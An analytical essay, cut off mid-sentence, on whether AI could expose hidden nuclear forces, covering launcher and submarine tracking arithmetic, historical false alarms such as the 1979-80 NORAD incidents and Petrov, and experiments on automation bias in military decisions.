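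Roads also help the attacker. A launcher on a single straight road must be within a stretch of length 2vt, and each warhead covers a length of 2R, so the number of warheads needed grows with vt/R instead of its square. The seventy-minute delay then requires 12 warheads instead of 136, and the eleven-minute delay requires two. Real road networks branch, so the true number lies between the single-road and open-ground estimates, and it rises if the launcher can drive into a forest. Winter-Levy mentions faster launchers as a low-tech defence, and doubling a launcher's speed on open ground quadruples the number of warheads needed.

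### Seeing a road and recognising a launcher

All of this assumes that somebody has found the launcher at least once. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, made the best-known case that hiding is becoming harder, which they summarise in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Their most striking figures are about accuracy against hardened missile silos, whose positions are fixed and known, so they don't measure how easily hidden weapons can be found. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying such a silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

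Lieber and Press contrast the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, with the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors available since. They also modelled how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover. Reviewing the full study in *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) found the coverage analysis impressive but pointed to a footnote where Lieber and Press concede that the result does not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. The modelling therefore supports a claim about a small country with few roads, though readers could easily assume it applies more broadly.

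Covering a road is also easier than recognising what is on it. In 2025 CSIS, a Washington research institute, published the first detailed open-source confirmation of a North Korean missile base at Sinpung-dong, 27 kilometres from the Chinese border. According to The Korea Daily's *New North Korea ICBM base discovered, nuclear threat to U.S. mainland*, the evidence for the base went back to 2003. CSIS thought the base held six to nine intercontinental missiles but could not tell which type. American intelligence may have known far more, and for longer. Still, analysts could study this fixed base at leisure, whereas in a war the launchers would leave it for sites North Korea has surveyed in advance.

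The position then has to reach someone who can act on it. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on missile proliferation, asked in Inside Science whether the United States could combine its satellite data "with very high reliability" and deliver it in time. AI can sort the data faster, but it does little to fix a jammed radio link or prevent delays when a commander wants a second opinion.

Pimpale raises a serious objection to these calculations in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*: Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them without any tracking. The calculations therefore apply only once the defender has raised its alert level and sent the launchers out. As a result, AI tracking adds more to an attack in a crisis, when both sides are already frightened, than to a surprise attack in peacetime.

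### Destroying all of them

Suppose the defender has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8%. At 99% per launcher, it is about 61%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.8% per launcher. The probabilities of the five steps multiply in the same way. If each step works 99% of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher about 95% of the time, so the chance of destroying all 50 is again about 8%.

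The attacks on different launchers are probably not independent. If the attacker uses the same software against every launcher, the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a 95% chance for each launcher means a 95% chance of destroying all 50 and a 5% chance of destroying none. This is better for the attacker on average, but one unfamiliar kind of camouflage could protect the whole force, and the attacker cannot rehearse realistically to find out. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

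Complete success may also be too strict a test. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, two or three of the 50 survive on average, and the attacker could try to shoot down their missiles. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably work against a single intercontinental missile, though their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage. Pimpale estimates that the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. A country with only a few mobile launchers and no other nuclear forces might therefore have reason to worry well before the attacker reached 99% per launcher. Russia and China also have silos and submarines, which the attacker would have to deal with at the same time. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, its retaliation would probably outweigh anything the attacker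 had gained.

### Why submarines are harder

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, commercial shipping adds more noise each year, and submarines have hulls, propellers and machinery designed to be quiet. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other.

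A rough calculation with invented detection ranges shows the scale of the search. Suppose a navy wants to watch 30 million square kilometres of ocean and each sensor can hear a submarine up to 10 kilometres away. One sensor covers about 314 square kilometres, so the navy needs about 95,000 of them. If better AI software doubles the range, the number falls to about 24,000, but somebody would still have to build, power and replace those sensors, some of them in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

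The sensors would also raise false alarms. If each one made one judgment an hour and mistook a whale or a freighter for a submarine once in 10,000 judgments, the navy would have nearly 60 false contacts a day, against perhaps a dozen real submarines. Software can lower the error rate, but it has few recordings of the quietest enemy submarines to learn from.

Submarines are easier targets than trucks in one respect, because they can move more slowly. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour can be at most 5 kilometres away after half an hour, while the launcher in the earlier example could be 20 kilometres away. The difficulty is staying in contact with the submarine and reporting its position. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so an acoustic message would take about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, assuming it was still audible, and it might reveal the sender.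 In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that small underwater drones have too little room for power and equipment to make real-time tracking easy. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, a study in the journal *International Security*, is the most direct recent test of the claim that AI can find hidden nuclear forces. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found only one real improvement, the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse. He judged even that incremental, and concluded that in the near term none of these technologies meaningfully threatens the missile submarines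 that can survive today.

The words "that can survive today" matter because some submarines are safer than others. Cote (2019) warns against generalising, since a submarine's safety depends on who owns it, who is looking for it and what technology each side has. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines have direct access to two oceans from their ports. China is getting better at searching for American submarines, but the Hoover Institution still describes them as "quite good at evading detection".

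*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that navies can also use better sensing and underwater vehicles to protect their own submarines from anything that tries to follow them. This suits Russia and China, which tend to keep their missile submarines closer to home. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick judges that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

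### Cheap decoys against cheap satellites

Defenders will adapt as attackers improve their software. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on countermeasures for launchers, ranging from netting over roads to decoy trucks. Launcher crews can also wait in tunnels or under bridges and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a government could attack the satellites, although that would be very provocative. Submarine crews can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and builders can make future submarines quieter.

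Decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If the defender adds 150 convincing dummies to its 50 launchers, the attacker needs about 680 warheads instead of the 170 in the earlier example. AI may help the attacker tell the dummies apart from the launchers, but it may also help the defender design them. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND paper, now argues that AI could make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could open opportunities for a disarming strike.

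The strongest recent case that an attacker could find hidden forces relies more on falling costs than on clever software. Govind Pimpale, writing in AI Frontiers in June 2026, argues that these forces have been safe mainly because finding them was too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to look for the surface wakes of moving submarines, plus laser satellites that can detect submarines up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would follow the submarines they found, and the radar satellites would also look for mobile launchers.

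Pimpale acknowledges that radar can detect the wakes only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that satellites can reveal a submarine only temporarily. The drones would therefore have to track it continuously, which Horowitz considers very difficult. Pimpale expects AI research to solve the problem of autonomous operation, but better autonomy does not by itself give a drone more energy or a longer communication range.

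His cost figures also fall short of a tenfold reduction. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated both, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so hardware would become only two or three times cheaper. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the production cost. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some of this saving, noting that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the argument depends on similar savings throughout the supply chain, while the defender's netting and dummy trucks are already cheap.

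Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that defenders will probably preserve enough uncertainty to deter an attack, but they add that very fast progress in AI could change this. Defenders might not have time to respond, and AI might invent detection methods that nobody has thought of. The calculations above cannot rule this out because they cover only known sensors and weapons, and a new kind of sensor would change the inputs. An attacker would still be limited by flight time and by the need to find nearly all the hidden forces at once.

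### What happened to earlier forecasts

In the late 1980s, the United States tried to use AI to find hidden nuclear forces. Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a research project that was meant to use expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. They write that the AI of the time struggled with such tasks. In 1991, the search for Iraq's launchers failed, even though Iraq was a far weaker enemy than the Soviet Union.

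Militaries have sometimes succeeded in finding hidden nuclear forces. Ludvik writes that people have largely considered American and Russian retaliatory forces invulnerable since at least the 1970s, yet for some of that time the US Navy was following Soviet missile submarines. Experts have tended to overestimate how well militaries can find forces on land, but at sea they have underestimated it. Because navies keep their successes secret, the public record probably understates how often experts have made the second mistake.

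Newer forecasts are harder to score. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, describes an Australian study of whether missile submarines could stay hidden over the next 30 years. It suggests that sensing, data analytics and AI "may forever change the balance" between hider and seeker. Sanchez's findings, six years later, show no sign of this, but the forecast period runs to about 2050, and a forecast that something may happen cannot be proved wrong. An opinion piece by David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, is similarly open-ended, saying that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are changing the contest between submarines and those hunting them.

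Chris McGuire, a former American official who has worked on both arms control and AI, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that it is infeasible for submarines to stay hidden given the detection technology on its way, and that the United States cannot bet on it even for the next 5 to 10 years. He argues that AI can separate signal from noise, so searchers will need much less signal. That is true, and Sanchez finds the same effect in sonar, but McGuire names no sensor that would deliver the signal over a whole ocean. He also relies partly on the size of the submarine, which he puts at "millions of tons", though an American missile submarine displaces about 20,000 tons. Vaddi, in the same conversation, does not think transparent oceans are close, though he can imagine them arriving in the coming years.

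### Whether fear of exposure is enough

This physics does not refute the pessimists' argument that fear of exposure can itself be destabilising. Geist and Lohn add that the fear can spread to countries that nobody was trying to threaten. If the United States learns to track a small nuclear power's launchers, Russia and China may expect the same technology to eventually threaten their own.

The calculation for 50 launchers shows why the two sides might see the same technology differently. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has only an 8% chance of destroying all 50, and should be very reluctant to try. The defender, however, would expect to lose 47 or 48 of them. It also does not know the attacker's true odds, so it may plan for something worse. Vaddi thinks that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces,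 though an increase that small would be useless to an attacker. Pimpale expects frightened governments to change their forces and launch plans well before anyone completes the satellites.

Such fear need not lead to war. Soviet submarines were exposed at times and no nuclear war followed, although the case is weaker if Soviet leaders did not know how exposed they were. Ludvik adds that small nuclear powers' ability to retaliate after a first strike has always been doubtful. Stronger enemies considered disarming them in several crises but did not attack in any of them. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. However, there are too few cases to detect a modest increase in risk.

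The argument from fear can also become impossible to disprove. A pessimist can say that governments will believe satellites can find submarines even if they can't, and that governments that seem calm will panic later. A country that moved its launchers out of garrison earlier in crises and gave AI tracking as its reason would be good evidence for the argument. Purchases of tracking equipment, such as China's undersea sensors, are weaker evidence because a navy may buy sensors to protect its own submarines.

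A government's fear also depends on what people say about the technology. If a navy secretly learned to track submarines, that would frighten nobody until the secret got out, but a confident public claim that submarines will soon be easy to find could alarm a government even if it were false. Experts who exaggerate the technology may therefore add to the danger they describe, while those who dismiss it too readily could leave a government with no time to build quieter submarines.

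## False alarms and accidents from the past

Nobody has seen an AI early-warning system fail in a nuclear crisis, but older warning systems have failed many times. People who warn about AI repeatedly cite the same few cases: American false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the Soviet alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and two aircraft that American Patriot missile crews shot down by mistake in 2003. None of these cases involved machine learning. They are evidence about how people handle a computer's mistake, and some are much better documented than others.

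### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is the American and Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings. In 1979 its officers could respond to a suspicious signal with three levels of conference call. The lowest linked the duty officers at the main command posts. A "threat assessment conference" added senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" brought in the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

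On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test appeared on live screens at NORAD and other command posts. The best account of the response is a secret memorandum to President Carter from his defence secretary, Harold Brown, which the White House aide William Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars and satellites, which also sent data directly to those officers, showed none. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

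The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had accidentally entered the live computers. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), was less sure how this had happened. He told the head of the Air Force that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

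Later accounts often describe a more dramatic military response than Brown did. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists describes bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces received orders to raise their alert level. His version is probably more reliable, because although he had an interest in sounding reassuring, he was writing in secret, days after the event, to a president who could check.

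Many people know the November 1979 false alarm mainly through a story that may belong to a different accident, in June 1980. In the story, which Robert Gates retold in his memoirs, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was phoned at three in the morning and told that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, as does Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a reprint of Kimball's article. The Arms Control Association's version of the same article dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits 1979. However, the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits the time of the call, and the fault behind it filled the screens with twos and zeros, which fits the figure of 2,200.

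### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip costing 46 cents apparently failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Pentagon's screens showed different numbers at different times, while NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no attack. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the displays at different posts did not match. The alert lasted about half an hour. An airborne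 command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Engineers then installed a software check to catch the fault if it recurred. It did recur on 6 June, but the check did not catch it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the U.S. Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and trusted the computers even less than before. He also worried that repeated false alarms could cause officers to ignore a real attack warning.

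These are the best-documented cases, because auditors, senators and officials with access to the staff wrote about them within about a year. In both years, officers caught the error by comparing processed data with the sensors' own reports. If an AI system merged everything into a single picture before anybody saw it, officers could lose that comparison unless the designers kept the original reports visible. Some of the tools the Pentagon now wants might merge data in this way.

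### Petrov and the people above him

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, note that tension was high at the time, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe. Petrov thought the number of missiles suspiciously low, and the ground radars had not detected them. He correctly reported a malfunction. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered the false alarm.

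In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war "could have easily resulted" if he had trusted the machine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on his screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation.

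Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks this goes well beyond what is known. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he calls Petrov's conduct commendable but says at least three levels of command stood above him (the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff). He is certain that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if nobody had, he writes, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, and no missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

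Podvig argues persuasively that Petrov was far from the launch decision, but "certain" is too strong. Nobody knows how tired generals would have interpreted the alarm if Petrov had endorsed it. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006), Podvig also explained that a country planning to launch on warning must design its procedures for speed and rely on its warning system. He thought both superpowers had judged this option worth the risk, which is hard to reconcile with a firm Soviet rule of waiting for explosions.

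In 2006, the Russian mission to the United Nations denied that any single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website sympathetic to Petrov, reproduces that statement with a rebuttal. The mission had an obvious reason to defend the Soviet system, and Russia does not seem to have published anything like the American reviews. Much of what outsiders know about that night comes from Petrov himself.

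The Petrov case is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Horowitz acknowledges that it had nothing to do with machine learning. Depp and Scharre argue that Petrov used an understanding of context that AI often lacks. But a programmer could have written both of his reasons into the software, which would then have flagged as suspect any very small attack that the radars had not confirmed. People are more useful when the clue is one no programmer anticipated, and the Petrov case does not really test that.

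### A research rocket and two friendly aircraft

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large research rocket rising from Norway. In the common account, which Global Issues repeats, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system. The radar had worked properly, but Norway's advance notice of the launch apparently never reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

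Podvig (2025) treats the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident and the 1983 alarm as the two most prominent early-warning events on the Soviet and Russian side. How dangerous the 1995 incident was depends on what Yeltsin might have done, and there is little public evidence about that. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) argued that no sensible leader would order an immediate strike on a warning of one or a few missiles. That seems right, but it assumes a sensible leader. Better software could not have done much about Norway's launch notice failing to arrive.

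The Patriot case is the closest to what people fear from AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an incoming missile. Depp and Scharre emphasise that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the system or have effective control of it. They blame a mix of human and technical failures without saying how much each contributed.

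Here a machine made a wrong identification, people went along with it, and nothing stopped the error, which shows that a person's approval can be worthless as a safeguard. But a Patriot crew has very little time and can fire without asking a president, so the case is much weaker evidence about a system with several command posts and independent sensors.

### Fragile organisations or working safeguards

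Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, drew the most pessimistic lesson from the American alarms in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He applied normal accident theory, which treats such failures as inevitable. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape instead of their own organisation, were reluctant to learn and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He also thought the same alarms could have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been tenser or a Soviet missile test had coincided with them.

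That coincidence is plausible. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States, so NORAD held a threat assessment conference. The chip failed eleven weeks later. If both had happened on the same night, officers checking the sensors would have found real missiles.

Hart and Goldwater reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980 and judged that the system as a whole had worked, because people corrected the machine's error. They defended the order to start the bombers' engines as a sensible precaution, since launching an attack would have required many more steps. Brown had found "considerable reassurance" in the 1979 alarm for similar reasons. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to defend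 America's land-based missiles against the charge that false alarms nearly caused a war.

An alarm's harmless ending is weak evidence that the warning system was robust, because a fragile system would usually produce the same result. How the alarm ended is more informative. Officers doubted the 1979 alarm within a minute, and the sensors gave them independent grounds for doubt, which supports the senators' view. The evidence against that view is that NORAD tested software on its live computers and that the first repair in June 1980 did not work. Brown had also assured Carter in 1979 that an accident of that kind could not recur, but within seven months a different fault had filled the screens with nonexistent missiles.

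The senators were probably right that these alarms did not come close to war, but the organisation kept producing new ones, as Sagan argued it would. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of later testimony to Congress, reports that NORAD had addressed its problems but that the false events had not stopped. Sagan's theory becomes difficult to refute, though, if every alarm that people catch counts as a sign of fragility. A fairer test would be whether new safeguards reduce the number of alarms that get past the first check.

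The safeguards also depend on policy. Bruce Blair, another scholar of nuclear command, argued that after American war plans began to include launch under attack in the late 1970s, the requirement to confirm an attack before launching weakened. Similarly, a new launch plan could leave operators less time to question an AI system, even if the system itself worked exactly as before.

### The alarms missing from the record

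Counts of past false alarms are subject to survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only the cases that turned out well. If 100 worlds each had 20 serious false alarms, and every alarm had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, about 36 of the worlds would avoid war. If the chance were 0.1%, about 98 would. In both cases, historians in the worlds that avoided war would find the same record of 20 harmless alarms.

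The record still has some value. If a few weapons had been launched by mistake, plenty of people would have survived to write about it, so the absence of any such account is some evidence that the risk per alarm is low. The inference is more disputed for a war that would have killed everyone, because nobody would be left to observe it. The Patriot case avoids the problem, since it is on record because nobody stopped the error.

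Secrecy and missing records distort the sample further. In June 1980 Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but pursue the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". An earlier fault, on 28 May, showed thousands of missiles for six seconds, and the public did not learn of it until 2012. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings from its own equipment, and its staff guessed there were two or three a year.

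Sometimes a false alarm is made public without its most alarming details. Hart and Goldwater listed one from 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a submarine-launched missile. Odom's description of his phone call that night as "chilling" did not appear until the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Secrecy probably makes the total number of alarms look lower than it is. It may also make the typical alarm look more dangerous than it was, because journalists and historians have little reason to investigate one that a duty officer quickly dismissed. Almost all the known cases come from the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so they are very weak evidence about warning systems in Pakistan or China.

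### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If the chance of use, p, were the same every year and each year were independent of the others, the probability of 81 years without use would be (1 − p)^81. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the annual chance. The rule of three is a shortcut that puts this bound at roughly 3/n for an event that has not happened in n trials. Here it gives 3/81, or 3.7% a year. The 3.8% near the start came from the same reasoning, but covered the 77 years since the Soviet Union also had the bomb.

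The true annual risk could be far below the upper bound, and the record gives little indication of how far. If the risk were 0.1% a year, there would be a 92% chance of 81 years without nuclear use, and at 1% a year the chance would still be 44%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the chance of nuclear use over the next 50 years would be 5% at a risk of 0.1% a year and nearly 40% at 1%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without nuclear use.

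The assumption of constant risk is also false, since the danger in October 1962 was different from the danger in 1995. As an extreme case, suppose all the risk since 1945 fell in five crisis years. The record would then rule out only a risk above about 45% in each of those years, and a 20% chance of nuclear war in each would easily fit the evidence.

False alarms are more numerous than wars, but counting them still gives only a weak estimate of the risk. Hart and Goldwater recorded 147 conferences held in the 18 months to June 1980 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached a threat assessment conference, and none reached the president. By the rule of three, the chance that any one of the 147 would reach him was at most about 2%. At nearly 100 conferences a year, that still allows about two calls to him a year. The count also doesn't show how he would have responded to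 a call.

None of this measures the effect of AI, which is too recent. Even if the AI era began three years ago, the absence of nuclear use since then would only rule out an annual risk above about 63%.

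## Experiments and wargames with people

Experiments are the best available evidence on automation bias, which matters both for false alarms and for AI advisers. Researchers can give hundreds of people the same problem, change only the advice they receive, and count how many change their minds, whereas nobody can rerun the false alarm of 26 September 1983 with a different officer in Petrov's place. The main drawback of experiments is that participants are not defending a real country.

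### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers defer too readily to a machine. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had ten seconds or less for each picture. An adviser then gave an answer, and the cadets could keep theirs or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether it was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

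In the easier rounds, where people could check the picture against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. The rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

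This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were mostly men, volunteered for the study, and took part three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the academy's teaching about AI helped, and the cadets did know more about AI. But in the statistical model, background in AI did not predict whether people followed bad advice.

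A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust the AI much more often than they trust it too much. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, although the paper describes it as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice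 in total, and the paper counts 1,592. If agreements are included, anyone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

Too little trust in automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

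The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it more than people who knew nothing or a lot, and the results fitted this. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

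The curve resembles Horowitz's account of trust in a technology moving from overconfidence to calibration, but the experiment compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone as they learned. It also counted switches to right and wrong answers alike, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, which is a bias only if unjustified. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the expert end of the curve.

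Neither experiment found that advice is especially persuasive because it comes from a machine. In the nine-country study, people switched most often for a thoroughly tested human analyst, although they preferred an AI to a human if both were still in testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, and whether it was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Much of the apparent automation bias in these experiments could be ordinary deference to a source with good credentials.

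Psychologists studied this problem long before modern AI. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task and gave some of them a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People without the aid monitored events better. Those with it missed events that it did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). In nuclear warning, an error of omission would be a missed attack, and an error of commission would be a false alarm that the staff pass on. The West Point study could detect only errors of commission.

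Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Operators of nuclear warning software that has worked well for years may therefore be the least prepared for it to fail.

### A simulated false alarm

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation comes from an undergraduate thesis. In it, 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

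One group had no AI. A second had an AI system that assessed the risk sensibly in all four of those crises, and a third had one that made an obvious error in one of them. The author wrote the AI's assessments, but participants believed they came from a real system. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

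In the group whose AI had always been reliable, 11 of 35 people (31.4%) launched nuclear weapons, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) in the group without an AI and 4 of 44 (9.1%) in the group that had seen the AI fail. The gap between the first two groups is about 23 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 41 percentage points. If two of the 11 had not launched, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

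A more basic gap in the design, which the author acknowledges, is that no group received the same warning from a human. Participants might have followed a trusted intelligence officer just as readily. Following the AI was also not clearly irrational, since it had been right all four times and the participants were mostly young people with no relevant expertise.

This thesis should not count for much by itself, because reviewers have not checked its data or analysis, and a striking result from a small sample often shrinks in repeat studies. But the effect is in the direction that older research would predict, and the design is worth repeating with several hundred officers and a human adviser for comparison.

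The most useful result may be that a single failure during practice brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. If this result holds up, such practice would be a cheap way to train operators. It might also teach them to ignore a correct warning, but the thesis could not test for this because its only scenario was a false alarm.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might hand launch decisions to a computer to make its threats more believable. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe because both sides know that carrying them out would invite retaliation. The risk of retaliation would not stop a computer from acting unless somebody programmed it to take that risk into account. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window so he can no longer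 swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three experiments in *Delegating Destruction*, registering their predictions in advance. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

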